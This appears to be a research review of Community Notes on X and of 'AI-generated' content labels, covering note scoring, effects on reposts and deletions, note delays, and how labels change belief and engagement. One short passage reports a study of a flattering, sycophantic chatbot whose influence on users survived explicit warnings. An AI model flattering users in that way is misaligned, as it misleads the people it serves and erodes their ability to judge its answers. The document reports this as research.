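Here *μ* is a baseline for all ratings, and *i*ᵤ is how generously the rater tends to rate. The two *f* terms place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. If both are on the same side, the product of these terms is positive, which raises the predicted rating regardless of the note's quality. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the helpfulness that neither generosity nor a shared viewpoint explains. X shows the note to everyone if *i*ₙ reaches 0.40, the note is not too one-sided, and it passes some further checks.

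The model also pulls *i*ₙ towards zero, as if every note started with about nine ratings of no helpfulness. Suppose a note has *k* real ratings, and *r* is their average after subtracting what generosity and viewpoint predict. To be shown, it needs

*r* ≥ 0.40 × (1 + 9/*k*).

A note with five ratings would need an *r* of 1.12, which is higher than the top rating. With ten ratings it would need 0.76, and with fifty, 0.47. This requirement stops a handful of friends from getting a note published, but it also holds back good notes that few people rate. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed every other check in the core model. About a third would have qualified with more ratings of the same quality, but many of these never received them.

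Most notes therefore stay hidden. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) found that about 10% are ever rated helpful, and that this share has broadly declined since May 2024. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of the 43,782 notes displayed between November 2022 and July 2024 later disappeared as more ratings came in.

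*The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that the posts hardest to fact-check received a note 5.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the easiest. Taking a missing note as a sign that a post is accurate would therefore be most misleading for the claims that are hardest to check.

### Estimating what would have happened without a note

Contributors tend to write notes on prominent posts, so a simple comparison with other posts would mislead, as would a before-and-after comparison. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tried to solve both problems with "synthetic controls". They tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, all of which had at least one proposed note. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. The method works like this:

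1. Record a noted post's views, replies, likes and reposts up to the moment its note appeared.
2. Find a weighted average of posts without a displayed note that followed the same path up to the same age.
3. Follow that average, the synthetic control, over the next 48 hours to estimate how the noted post would have done without its note.
4. Subtract one from the other.

Suppose a post has 1,000 reposts when its note appears and 1,100 two days later. A weighted average of the repost counts of two posts without notes (70% one, 30% the other) was also 1,000 at the same age, but reached 1,200 two days later. The estimate would be that the note prevented 100 reposts, which halves the growth after the note but cuts the total by only 8%.

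As a check, the researchers pretended each note had appeared an hour earlier. They found no effect during that hour, as expected. The table shows their main results, with totals counted 48 hours after each note appeared.

| | Change in growth after the note | Change in the post's total |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

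Views fell much less than reposts, so many people still saw the posts, but fewer endorsed or shared them. Chains of reposts also became shorter, by more than their smaller overall size would explain. Slaughter and colleagues think notes may influence people who receive a post through someone else's repost more than those who get it directly from its author.

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) found some support for that idea in a larger study. The researchers collected 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024 and matched each post that had a displayed note with a similar one that didn't. They compared how sharing changed in the two groups. Notes reduced reposts by 61.2% on average in the 12 hours after they appeared. The reduction was 68.2% among people who had never interacted with the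 post's author and 58.6% among those who had.

Left-leaning and right-leaning users responded almost identically, with reductions of 62.5% and 62.6%. This agrees with the survey finding that fact-check labels generally work across party lines. But notes had less effect on political posts and on posts from influential accounts.

Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément (2024), in *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts*, also estimated that notes cut reposts by almost half. The estimates share a weakness, because X did not assign notes to posts at random. A note may be approved just as clear evidence against a post emerges. If the same evidence reaches people through the news or the replies, some would have stopped sharing the post anyway, and all of these methods would count that drop as an effect of the note.

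X ran a randomised test during the pilot, which avoids this problem. Slaughter and colleagues report that people who saw notes were 25 to 34% less likely to like or repost misleading posts. A smaller figure is expected because the test measured individual decisions and not their effects on other people's sharing. The test is good evidence that notes change behavior, but we can't tell from it how much of the 46% or 61% is due to notes. Even 25% is several times the effect that accuracy advertisements had in platform trials.

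### Late notes and small totals

If a share *s* of a post's reposts comes before the note, and the note cuts the rest by a proportion *d*, the post's total falls by

(1 − *s*) × *d*.

Laprevotte cites research in which notes became visible after roughly 80% of a post's engagement. If the same share of reposts comes before the note, and the note reduces later reposts by 46%, total reposts fall by about 9%. If the note had appeared after only 20% of the reposts, the total would have fallen by 37%. A more persuasive late note couldn't match this, because even one that stopped all further sharing would reduce the total by only 20%.

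The figures from Slaughter and colleagues imply slightly better timing. Notes reduced reposts by 46.1% after they appeared but by 11.6% in total, so about a quarter of reposts would have come after the note if it had had no effect. Chuai and colleagues estimate that notes reduced reposts over a post's first 36 hours by 14.9%, averaged across posts. The average post received 1,792 reposts instead of a predicted 2,222, a fall of 19%. The second figure gives more weight to widely shared posts.

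Notes in that study took a median of 18.1 hours to appear, while posts with notes typically reached half of their 36-hour repost total in about six hours. *The trust consensus paradox*, by ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, reports a median delay of more than 15 hours. Chuai and colleagues estimate that showing every note two hours after the post would have cut reposts by 52.3%, and that showing notes after more than 24 hours would have made no significant difference.

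Delay also helps explain why an earlier study found no effect. Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, examined tweets from July 2021 to April 2023, before and after notes became public. They found no significant fall in retweets or likes of misleading tweets. But they had only each tweet's total, and totals vary so much between tweets that even a large fall in the last fifth of a tweet's retweets would be hard to detect. Notes also took longer to appear then. The two results are therefore compatible, and the null result is more relevant to what the early system achieved overall.

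These reductions apply only to posts that receive a note. In the data from Slaughter and colleagues, 16.9% of the posts for which someone proposed a note received one. If those posts were shared as often as the others, an 11.6% reduction in their reposts would lower reposts across the whole group by about 2%. The reduction for misleading posts alone would be larger, because some of the posts without notes were not misleading.

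To speed up Community Notes, X has let AI systems write notes since September 2025, though human contributors still decide which ones the public sees. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at X's parent company, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that the number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% in the following year. In June 2026, the company's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown. On posts where other writers also proposed a note, it submitted the first one 60% of the time.

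Human ratings have not kept up with the number of notes. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) found that contributors and AI systems submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35%. The total number of ratings therefore grew by only about 3% (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03). Writing notes faster can't remove the part of the delay that comes from waiting for people to rate them.

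Laprevotte suggests publishing a note once its ratings are stronger than those of several notes X has already accepted. In a test on past data, this rule published notes a median of 0.9 hours earlier than X had, which would be only a small part of an 18-hour delay. The rule also published 35,945 additional notes, which would matter more than the time saved.

### Authors who delete their posts

Notes can also lead users to delete their posts. Chuai and colleagues tested this by comparing posts whose notes scored just above 0.40, the threshold for showing a note publicly, with posts whose notes scored just below it. The two sets should be nearly identical except for whether the public can see the notes. They found that a public note raised the odds of deletion by 94.3%.

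A 94.3% increase in the odds of deletion is a smaller increase in the probability. If 10 in 100 authors would delete their posts anyway, it raises that number to about 18. Renault and colleagues estimated an 80% increase in the probability, which also gives 18. *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* also used the threshold method but found a smaller effect. According to the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?*, which describes the study, authors were 32% more likely to delete posts with public notes, which would raise 10 in 100 to about 13. The study covered 264,600 posts from mid-2024 and early 2025, after the period that Chuai and colleagues studied, so the effect may have weakened. Differences in method could also explain the gap.

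Chuai and colleagues attribute deletion mainly to posters' concern for their reputation. X's enforcement is an unlikely cause, since they found no jump at the threshold in posts that became unavailable through suspension or privacy settings.

Deletion stops further sharing, even among loyal followers who would have ignored a note. But it also removes the correction, so people who have already seen the post may never learn that it was misleading. Engagement with authors rose in the short term after their posts received notes but fell in the long term, according to *How Does Crowdsourced Fact-Checking Approach Tackling Misinformation Affect Audience Engagement?* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2025).

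### Twitter's labels in the 2020 election

Before Community Notes, Twitter's staff decided which tweets to label. In its 2020 election update, the company said it had labelled about 300,000 tweets as disputed or potentially misleading between 27 October and 11 November, or 0.2% of tweets about the US election. It also said that about 74% of the people who viewed those tweets saw them after the label or warning appeared. If that figure is right, these labels were much better timed than most community notes.

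The labels' effect is much harder to determine. Neither the 29% fall in quote tweets that Twitter reported nor the New York University comparison of Trump's tweets isolates it, partly because Twitter didn't choose which tweets to label at random. Some labelled tweets also had a warning screen and limits on retweets, likes and replies. In the same weeks, Twitter's prompt to quote instead of retweet was reducing sharing across the whole site.

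Twitter didn't publish a score for its election labels, so researchers can't compare tweets on either side of a threshold the way they can with Community Notes. The company could have withheld labels from a small random group of users, but it would then have knowingly shown them unlabelled falsehoods during an election.

Chuai and colleagues cite internal Facebook data suggesting that labels on false election posts reduced total sharing by about 8%. That is close to the 9% in the timing example, but the similarity could be a coincidence because we don't know when the labels appeared or how Facebook made the comparison.

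### Does the effect wear off?

Community Notes show no sign of becoming less effective so far. Chuai and colleagues found that notes became more effective in the months after October 2022. But part of this increase may come from notes appearing faster, and the trend isn't based on the same users over time, so individual users could have become less responsive while the system improved. Notes are also fairly rare and each has different content, which makes them a weak test of whether repeated exposure reduces the effect.

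Security warnings are a harder test, because they look much the same each time. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) used brain scans and eye tracking to measure how people responded to computer security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined with repetition and recovered only partly between days, but it declined less when the warnings changed their appearance. In their three-week field experiment with warnings about phone app permissions, people heeded the standard warnings much less by the end, while those who saw warnings with a changing design kept heeding them at a high rate.

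Medical software interrupts doctors with alerts about drugs and reminders about care, many of which repeat what the doctor already knows. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder in the same visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. If the first effect compounds, a reminder that arrives with three others is about a third as likely to be accepted as one alone (0.7³ = 0.34).

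These are correlations, and patients with complicated illnesses both trigger more reminders and leave clinicians less time to deal with them. But the same study found that responses to newly introduced reminders did not decline steadily over the months. Clinicians seem to have responded less because they received too many reminders with no new information, not simply because a reminder had been in use for a long time.

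Someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day would see a fixed notice beneath the answers more than 7,000 times a year. The security research predicts that they would soon stop looking at it. The medical research predicts that they would lose little by ignoring it, because the notice is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Changing its colour or position might regain some attention but would not make it more informative. Showing a notice only when there is a specific reason for doubt would address both problems, if the system can identify those cases reliably.

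## Does an "AI-generated" label change what people believe?

An "AI-generated" label usually makes people believe images and headlines slightly less, but it does little to help them tell true from false. In experiments that included accurate content, belief in that content fell too. The label seems to make little difference to how much an AI-written argument for a policy persuades readers.

Going by research on fact-check labels, an "AI-generated" label should reduce belief, but it should have a smaller effect than a fact-check and act more like a general warning. The label states where the content came from, not whether its claims are true, so readers have to infer what the origin implies. If they take it as a sign of falsehood, they will doubt accurate content as well.

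### Process and harm labels on misleading images

The main test with images is *Labeling AI-generated media online*, which reports two survey experiments run in October and December 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-made and misleading. Most saw a label in a small banner under the image, and a control group saw no label. Participants did an unrelated task before rating how much they believed the post's main claims, so any effect of the label had to last through a short distraction.

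On average, labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. The first compared four wordings modelled on existing labels and policies. The second tested a process statement, that the image was "generated using artificial intelligence" or "edited or digitally altered", and a harm statement, that the image "could mislead people". Participants saw one, both or neither.

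| Experiment | Label | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| First | "AI-Generated" | −0.14 |
| First | "False" | −0.23 |
| First | "Manipulated" | −0.27 |
| Second | AI-generated | about −0.23 |
| Second | Could mislead | about −0.21 |
| Second | Altered, and could mislead | −0.28 |
| Second | AI-generated, and could mislead | −0.34 |

The two approximate figures follow from the average effects the paper reports for each part. If responses follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.14 standard deviations leaves 44 of 100 people above the control group's average, and a fall of 0.34 leaves 37.

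The evidence that harm labels work better than process labels is mixed. "Manipulated" lowered belief significantly more than "AI-Generated" did, but "False" did not. In the second experiment, the AI statement worked about as well as the harm statement. Combining the two statements had the largest effect, but it was smaller than the sum of their separate effects (0.44), perhaps because either statement alone is enough to make some readers suspicious. For belief in the claims, though, that difference could be due to chance.

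Participants said the labels mentioning AI explained the most about how the image was made. But on average they said every label helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, even labels that didn't mention truth. Every image in these experiments was misleading, so people who inferred "false" from "AI-generated" were always right. The results can't show how the same inference affects harmless or accurate posts.

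### When the labelled content is true

Altay and Gilardi ran early tests of labels on headlines, in experiments from August 2023 and March 2024. In the first, participants saw true and false news stories with either the original headline or ChatGPT's version. Labeling every ChatGPT headline lowered its accuracy rating by 0.21 points on a six-point scale, with similar drops for true and false stories. Human-written headlines that wrongly carried the label were also believed less, so people were reacting to the label and not to the writing. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions as 0.23 points more accurate than the originals.

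The "AI-generated" label lowered participants' ratings, averaged across accuracy and sharing, by 2.7 percentage points, while a "False" label lowered them by 9.3, so participants didn't treat the two labels as equivalent. But lowering ratings of true and false headlines equally doesn't help people tell them apart.

The second experiment tested why people marked the headlines down. Some participants read a definition of "AI-generated" before they began:

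- AI had improved the clarity and style of a journalist's article.
- AI had written a first draft from sources that a journalist provided.
- AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article.

The label had no significant effect on people who read either of the first two definitions. Those who read the third rated labelled headlines 0.08 points lower, and those who read no definition rated them 0.10 points lower. People who get no explanation therefore seem to assume that AI did everything. A platform could correct that assumption by adding a sentence of explanation, which a tag such as "AI info" doesn't provide.

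Labels on images show a similar pattern. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* paired true and false claims with AI-made and human-made pictures. People correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But people in the groups with labels were also less likely to accept true claims with AI images, and the labels affected how they judged claims with unlabelled photographs. Across all claims, people's ability to tell true from false (*d′*) was 0.41 with labels and 0.47 without.

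That decline only just reached statistical significance (*p* = .046). The researchers also had to create the true claims with AI images by rewriting the captions of misleading posts, so the rewritten posts may have seemed odder than real ones. The study is better evidence that labels failed to improve judgment than that they harmed it.

A label that lowers belief in true and false content equally can still be useful if most of the labelled content is false. Suppose a platform labels 100 AI-made posts. If 80 of them make false claims, the label wrongly lowers belief in the other 20, but if only 10 do, it wrongly lowers belief in 90. Because a process label applies to all AI content, its value depends on how often people use AI to make false claims, which the platform doesn't control.

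### A study in which false posts gained belief

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, found that an AI label had a worse effect than reducing the credibility of accurate and false posts equally. In spring 2024, 433 people in China rated the credibility of eight short posts about food safety and disease prevention, written in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 had written all eight. Four were accurate, and four were based on rumours that a Chinese science body had debunked. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice reading "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

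The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised that of false posts by about 0.7 points, a figure implied by the published coefficients. Because the notice was assigned at random, the difference is unlikely to have come from the posts themselves.

Lin and Zhang suggest that people think of machines as objective, so the notice makes a false but factual-sounding claim seem more neutral. They argue that an accurate post depends more on explanation, so it loses credibility when readers learn that no human expert stands behind it. They add that public attitudes to AI are more favourable in China than in the West, which might explain why Western studies have not found the same thing.

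But they didn't ask participants whether AI seemed objective, and it isn't obvious why seeming objective would help only the false posts. People with more negative attitudes to AI did give false posts about food a smaller boost, as the explanation predicts, but attitudes made no significant difference for posts about disease.

The choice of posts allows a simpler explanation. After a pretest, the researchers kept accurate posts that readers had rated above 3.5 and false ones rated between 1.5 and 2.5, so the two sets started on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint, 3. If the notice only made people less sure of their own judgment, they would give more ratings near the middle. For example, ratings of accurate posts might drop from 4.0 to 3.8 and ratings of false ones rise from 2.0 to 2.2, without anyone trusting AI more.

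But uncertainty alone would probably shift both sets by similar amounts, and the rise seems to have been more than three times the fall. An experiment could separate the explanations by including false posts that people find convincing. If readers see machines as objective, the notice should raise belief in those posts too, whereas uncertainty should lower it. Until then, the result gives reason to doubt that AI labels protect people from false health advice, but it is weak evidence that labels generally make falsehoods more believable.

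### Arguments persuade with or without the label

Gallegos and colleagues tested arguments instead of claims about events. GPT-4o wrote messages about four policies that Americans seldom discuss, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025) gives "College athletes should be paid salaries" as an example of a title. Most participants believed the AI label but found the message no less persuasive.

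On average, the messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw the AI label were 0.11 points more supportive than people who saw no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label is therefore unlikely to have reduced the messages' effect by more than about 1.7 points, or 18%. People told that a human expert had written the message moved about one point more than those told that AI had, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

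Several features of the study made a null result more likely. The label credited "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", which sounds like a recommendation. In the group with no label, 31% guessed that AI had written the message and many others were unsure, so the study was partly comparing people who had been told about the AI with people who already suspected it. The researchers also chose topics on which few people hold firm views. That made persuasion easier to detect, but a label might matter more when readers are looking for a reason to dismiss an argument.

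Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested a plainer label in mid-2024. They showed 3,861 British adults, recruited from a random sample of addresses, a news-style article about universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). Half saw a version that ended with the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The label lowered the article's accuracy rating by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy, but it did not significantly change support for it.

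This suggests that people can trust a text less without changing their view of what it proposes. However, Wang and colleagues did not measure support before people read the article, so it is possible that the article persuaded nobody and the label had no persuasion to reduce. The American study is stronger on this point because participants' views did change, although some may have reported a change because they thought the researchers expected one.

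Other studies disagree about whether an AI label makes a text less persuasive. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a misleading text about economics influenced readers regardless of whether the researchers credited it to a human or an AI. But the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, and strong arguments made up for only part of the loss. It also describes a study in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a chatbot, and their belief in the theories fell more when they thought they were talking to a human.

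### Deepfakes that still influence warned viewers

Unlike an argument, a video of a confession has no value as evidence if the confession never happened. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested whether people would disregard such a video. In two of its three experiments, participants watched a deepfake in which a fictional official, John Carter, admitted taking a bribe. Some first read a warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". A control group saw a version in which background noise hid the confession. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to 3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

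| Second experiment | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|
| Confession hidden by noise | −0.29 |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 |
| Deepfake, general warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 |
| Deepfake, warning about this video | 0.62 |

The specific warning removed about 63% of the video's effect (1.52 of 2.43 points). But warned viewers still leaned towards thinking Carter was guilty, including those who said they believed the video was fake. In the first experiment, 54% of those who said it was fake concluded that Carter was guilty because of what he said in the video, compared with 12% of the control group. A third experiment, about a vegan influencer who seemed to admit eating meat, had similar results.

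Some of that influence may come from the study's design. Carter is an invented character, and nothing else in the story shows whether he took a bribe. Participants may have treated the confession as part of the plot, much as film audiences judge a character guilty while knowing the film is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They also excluded people who couldn't recall details from the video, such as where Carter said the money was hidden. Anyone who stopped listening after reading that the video was fake would have failed that check, so the remaining participants may have taken the warning less seriously than the public would.

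Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) excluded nobody in this way in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, and recruited 1,250 people for each of two experiments. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a politician as the driver. Some viewers were warned that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was therefore likely to be false. They found the politician less guilty than unwarned viewers did, but guiltier than people who had only read about the crash. Even when a voiceover added that the witness had convictions for fraud, about half of the video's effect remained.

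Spearing and colleagues suggest that people keep using the accusation because they dislike an incomplete story, and the warning takes away the only named suspect without supplying another. If so, a label that also says what really happened should work better than one that only says the video is fake. But this crash was fictional too, so the larger samples don't show whether people would be as reluctant to dismiss a fake video of a real politician.

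Warnings also damaged trust in genuine video. The second experiment about Carter included a version filmed with a real actor and no AI. Viewers rated Carter's guilt at 2.18 without a warning, 1.49 with the general warning, and 1.29 with a warning that wrongly called the video a deepfake. The general warning didn't significantly change whether viewers thought the video was fake. A mistaken label could help a guilty person dismiss real evidence.

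### Why the results differ

Most of these results fit together if a label reduces belief only to the extent that the belief depends on where the content came from. A photograph supports a claim because a camera recorded the scene, and an "AI-generated" label removes that support. Readers can't check a headline from its text alone, so they rely on whoever wrote it to get the facts right. They can weigh the reasons in an argument without knowing who wrote it, so a label should have less effect there.

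| Content | Why someone might believe it | Notice | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading image | It looks like a photograph of the event | "AI-generated" | Less belief in the claim |
| News headline | A journalist presumably checked it | "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" | Lower accuracy ratings, true or false |
| Article about a policy | Partly its facts, partly its reasons | "Generated by ChatGPT" | Lower accuracy ratings, same support for the policy |
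| Policy argument | Its reasons | "Expert AI model" | No significant change |
| Deepfake confession | The man seems to admit it | "Flagged as a deepfake" | Much lower guilt ratings, but still above the control group |

The medium alone explains less, because headlines and policy arguments are both text, yet the label lowered belief only in the headlines. The deepfake results partly fit the explanation. The warning had a large effect, but viewers who relied only on the video's origin would have ignored the confession completely. Seeing and hearing someone confess seems to leave an impression that knowing the video is fake doesn't fully remove.

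The studies also measured different outcomes: those on images and headlines measured whether people thought a claim was true, while those on arguments mainly measured whether people supported a policy, which depends on values as well as facts. Wang and colleagues measured both for one article and got different results, so the choice of measure probably explains some of the disagreement between studies. But Gallegos and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy ratings either, possibly because their label was flattering, so the choice of measure can't explain all of it.

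No study here varied the medium, the type of content and the wording together, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. Simpler comparisons are also scarce. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a systematic review of journalism research, found only ten studies on disclosure, and several of those changed the stated author along with the disclosure.

Wording matters most when the content is false. A platform that wants people to disbelieve a fake image should say that it is false or misleading, and can add that AI made it. But someone has to check the claim first, and fact-checking is slow and covers few claims. A platform can automatically add a process label, which says only that AI made the content, but this also lowers belief in accurate AI content and may make unlabelled images seem more genuine.

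Stronger wording may still change what people think of a source more than it changes the source's influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested notices on a flattering chatbot with 2,610 participants. A plain AI disclosure didn't significantly change how they saw the chatbot. Explicit warnings about flattery made them trust it slightly less, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but didn't reduce its influence on them. Similarly, in *From AI labels to trust*, a label made AI-generated videos seem less authentic but had no direct effect on trust. Asking people whether a label made them more sceptical is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what they believe afterwards.

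Familiarity with AI could weaken these effects further. Wang and colleagues gave half their participants a short explanation of generative AI before the article. The label lowered accuracy ratings by about 0.08 points in that group and by about 0.24 points among people who got no explanation. Part of the penalty may therefore have been a reaction to something new, and most of the experiments described here date from 2023 and 2024. In the April 2025 survey for *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, however, labels still lowered belief in both true and false claims shown with AI images.

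## Does an "AI-generated" label change what people do?

Posts and ads with an AI label tend to get fewer likes and clicks, though several experiments have found no effect. Labeled posts lose attention even when they deceive nobody, so honest creators have a reason to hide their use of AI.

Research on fact-check labels predicts that an "AI-generated" label will have a small effect on behavior. Fact-check labels reduce sharing slightly less than they reduce belief, and "AI-generated" gives people less reason to hold back than "False" does. But the comparison is weak, because fact-check studies measure whether people pass on falsehoods. Many AI-made posts are advertising or entertainment, such as dance videos, which few people like for their accuracy.

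The direct evidence seems contradictory. An "AI-generated" label alone had little effect on people's stated willingness to engage with misleading images, according to LeeYouk. But ordinary TikTok posts got 7 to 8% fewer likes when their creators disclosed using AI.

### Fewer likes on TikTok

TikTok (2023) introduced a label that creators could add to AI-made posts, and its rules required them to disclose realistic AI images, audio and video. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024), in *Made with AI*, used this policy to study how audiences respond. According to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, a summary of the 2026 version, they analysed 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts. Likes fell, and a combined measure of engagement fell by 7%.

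The working paper's summary describes a comparison of posts before and after disclosure became mandatory, while Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* describes a comparison of posts with a disclosure and similar posts without one. Researchers can combine the two by comparing how each group changed. Suppose AI-made posts averaged 1,000 likes before the policy and 950 after it, while other posts rose from 1,000 to 1,020. The estimated effect would be a loss of 70 likes (the 50 that AI-made posts lost plus the 20 that other posts gained), or about 7%.

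Any of these comparisons could be biased, because creators decide which posts to label. If they mostly disclose AI use on posts they made quickly, those posts might have done badly anyway. Viewers may also have grown tired of AI videos over the same months, labelled or not. And if TikTok's recommendation system showed labelled posts to fewer people, likes would fall even if no viewer cared about the label.

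Experiments avoid these problems by assigning the disclosure at random. Carney and colleagues ran eight, with analysis plans registered in advance, and concluded that disclosure reduces engagement. The label itself therefore probably explains at least part of the drop on TikTok, though the experiments can't show how much.

### A weaker bond with the creator

Carney and colleagues attribute the loss to a weaker parasocial connection, the one-sided bond people feel with someone they follow. Science Says reports that people felt 14.5% less connected to creators who disclosed AI use and thought those creators had put in 15.6% less effort. Worries about quality, wariness of artificial content and a general dislike of AI did not explain the effect.

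The best support for this account comes from varying how much effort the disclosure implies. When the disclosure named Photoshop's neural filters, an AI editing feature, people assumed the creator had worked harder than with a generic AI label, and the loss of connection disappeared. But naming an editing tool also suggests that a person made the original picture, so people may have been responding to AI's smaller role as well as to the extra effort.

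Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026), in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, found a similar pattern in two online experiments with 325 and 371 people. Participants viewed Instagram profiles whose pictures were labelled human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, reports how many percentage points lower emotional engagement was than with the "human-created" label.

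| Type of post | "AI-enhanced" | "AI-generated" |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional, such as an influencer's sunset | −24 | −46 |
| Informative, such as a product explanation | −13 | −27 |

The larger loss for emotional posts fits the idea that people want such posts to come from a person. But these figures are not comparable with the 7% on TikTok, because they measure self-reported feelings rather than likes, and because the comparison pictures carried a "human-created" label, which may have made them more appealing.

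If labels work by weakening the viewer's bond with the creator, that would help explain why they had so little effect on misleading images, since someone who sees a fake news photograph from a stranger has no such bond to lose.

Survey experiments may also be too small to detect a loss like TikTok's. Sherlock Communications describes a 2025 experiment with 911 people in which labels helped participants recognise AI content but did not significantly change their willingness to like, comment or share. If 20% of people would like a post without a label, a 7% relative reduction would lower that to 18.6%. With each person judging one post, researchers would need about 12,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing each person several posts would reduce that number, but an experiment with 911 people could still easily miss the effect.

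*Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) found that adding detail to a label made it seem more transparent but did not change engagement among 105 participants. This suggests that platforms can explain more without losing further engagement. It does not suggest that having a label makes no difference.

Labels may also put people off by confusing them. Gong, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that unclear AI labels caused discomfort, which led people to avoid the content. But Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes a study of short videos in which disclosure increased engagement while lowering the content's perceived quality. A like or a comment can express curiosity or annoyance as well as approval.

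### Clicks on labelled ads

An advertising study by Hyesoo Lee, Vilma Todri, Panagiotis Adamopoulos and Anindya Ghose reported the largest loss. Its abstract, in Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), says that disclosing AI use made ads up to 31.5% less effective. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* describes this as a fall in click-through rate, the share of an ad's appearances that lead to a click.

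The 31.5% does not isolate the label. According to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, it compares labelled AI ads with unlabelled ads by human designers, so the picture and the label both differ. Dataïads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, a blog post by a company that sells AI advertising tools, gives the click-through rates from the field test on Google's ad network:

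| Ad | Clicks per 1,000 times shown |
|---|---|
| Human-made, no label | 37.3 |
| AI-made, no label | 44.4 |
| AI label | 25.6 |

Unlabelled AI ads did better than human-made ones, so the label's own effect may be larger than 31.5%. The drop from 44.4 clicks without the label to 25.6 with it is 42%, but this figure is rough because the study labelled both AI-made and AI-edited ads, and the 25.6 may cover both.

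The test covered 105,999 ad views, so a difference of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. But all the ads were for cosmetics and beauty products. A label may hurt these ads more than it would hurt an ad for insurance, because an AI-made picture of shiny hair is no evidence that a shampoo works.

Other tests of ads have found smaller effects or none. In a survey experiment described in NIM's *Transparency without trust*, people said they were slightly less inclined to click on an ad when told that its picture was AI-made and not a photograph. TV Technology's *Study* reports that MediaScience, a research company, tested four AI labels on video ads with 900 Americans. None of the labels significantly changed how much people liked the ad or which brand they chose.

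People did notice MediaScience's labels. Awareness that AI had made the ad rose by 36% when a text label was shown throughout, and people remembered ads with text labels better. But if the 900 people were spread evenly over the four labels and a control group, each group had only 180, so the test could have missed a modest loss. MediaScience also has an interest in the result because it develops an AI video platform.

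Labels may matter mainly because they make people think a picture is AI-made, and people can suspect that without a label. *AI in disguise* analysed more than 16 billion views of display ads and found that AI-made images got more clicks than human-made ones only when they did not look AI-made.

### Signing up for a newsletter

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, studied how people respond both to a label and to their own suspicion that an image is AI-made. They showed 2,870 British adults an article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. Participants saw either the original agency photograph or a closely matched AI image, with or without a line stating its source. They then chose whether to get the site's weekly newsletter, and afterwards said whether they thought the picture was AI-made.

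| Picture | Asked for the newsletter | Thought the picture was AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no credit | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| Photograph, agency credit | 39.3% | 42.9% |
| AI image, no label | 37.0% | 45.8% |
| AI image, AI label | 37.2% | 51.6% |

None of the differences in sign-ups was statistically significant. But people who thought the picture was AI-made were about 10 points less likely to sign up, whichever picture they had seen.

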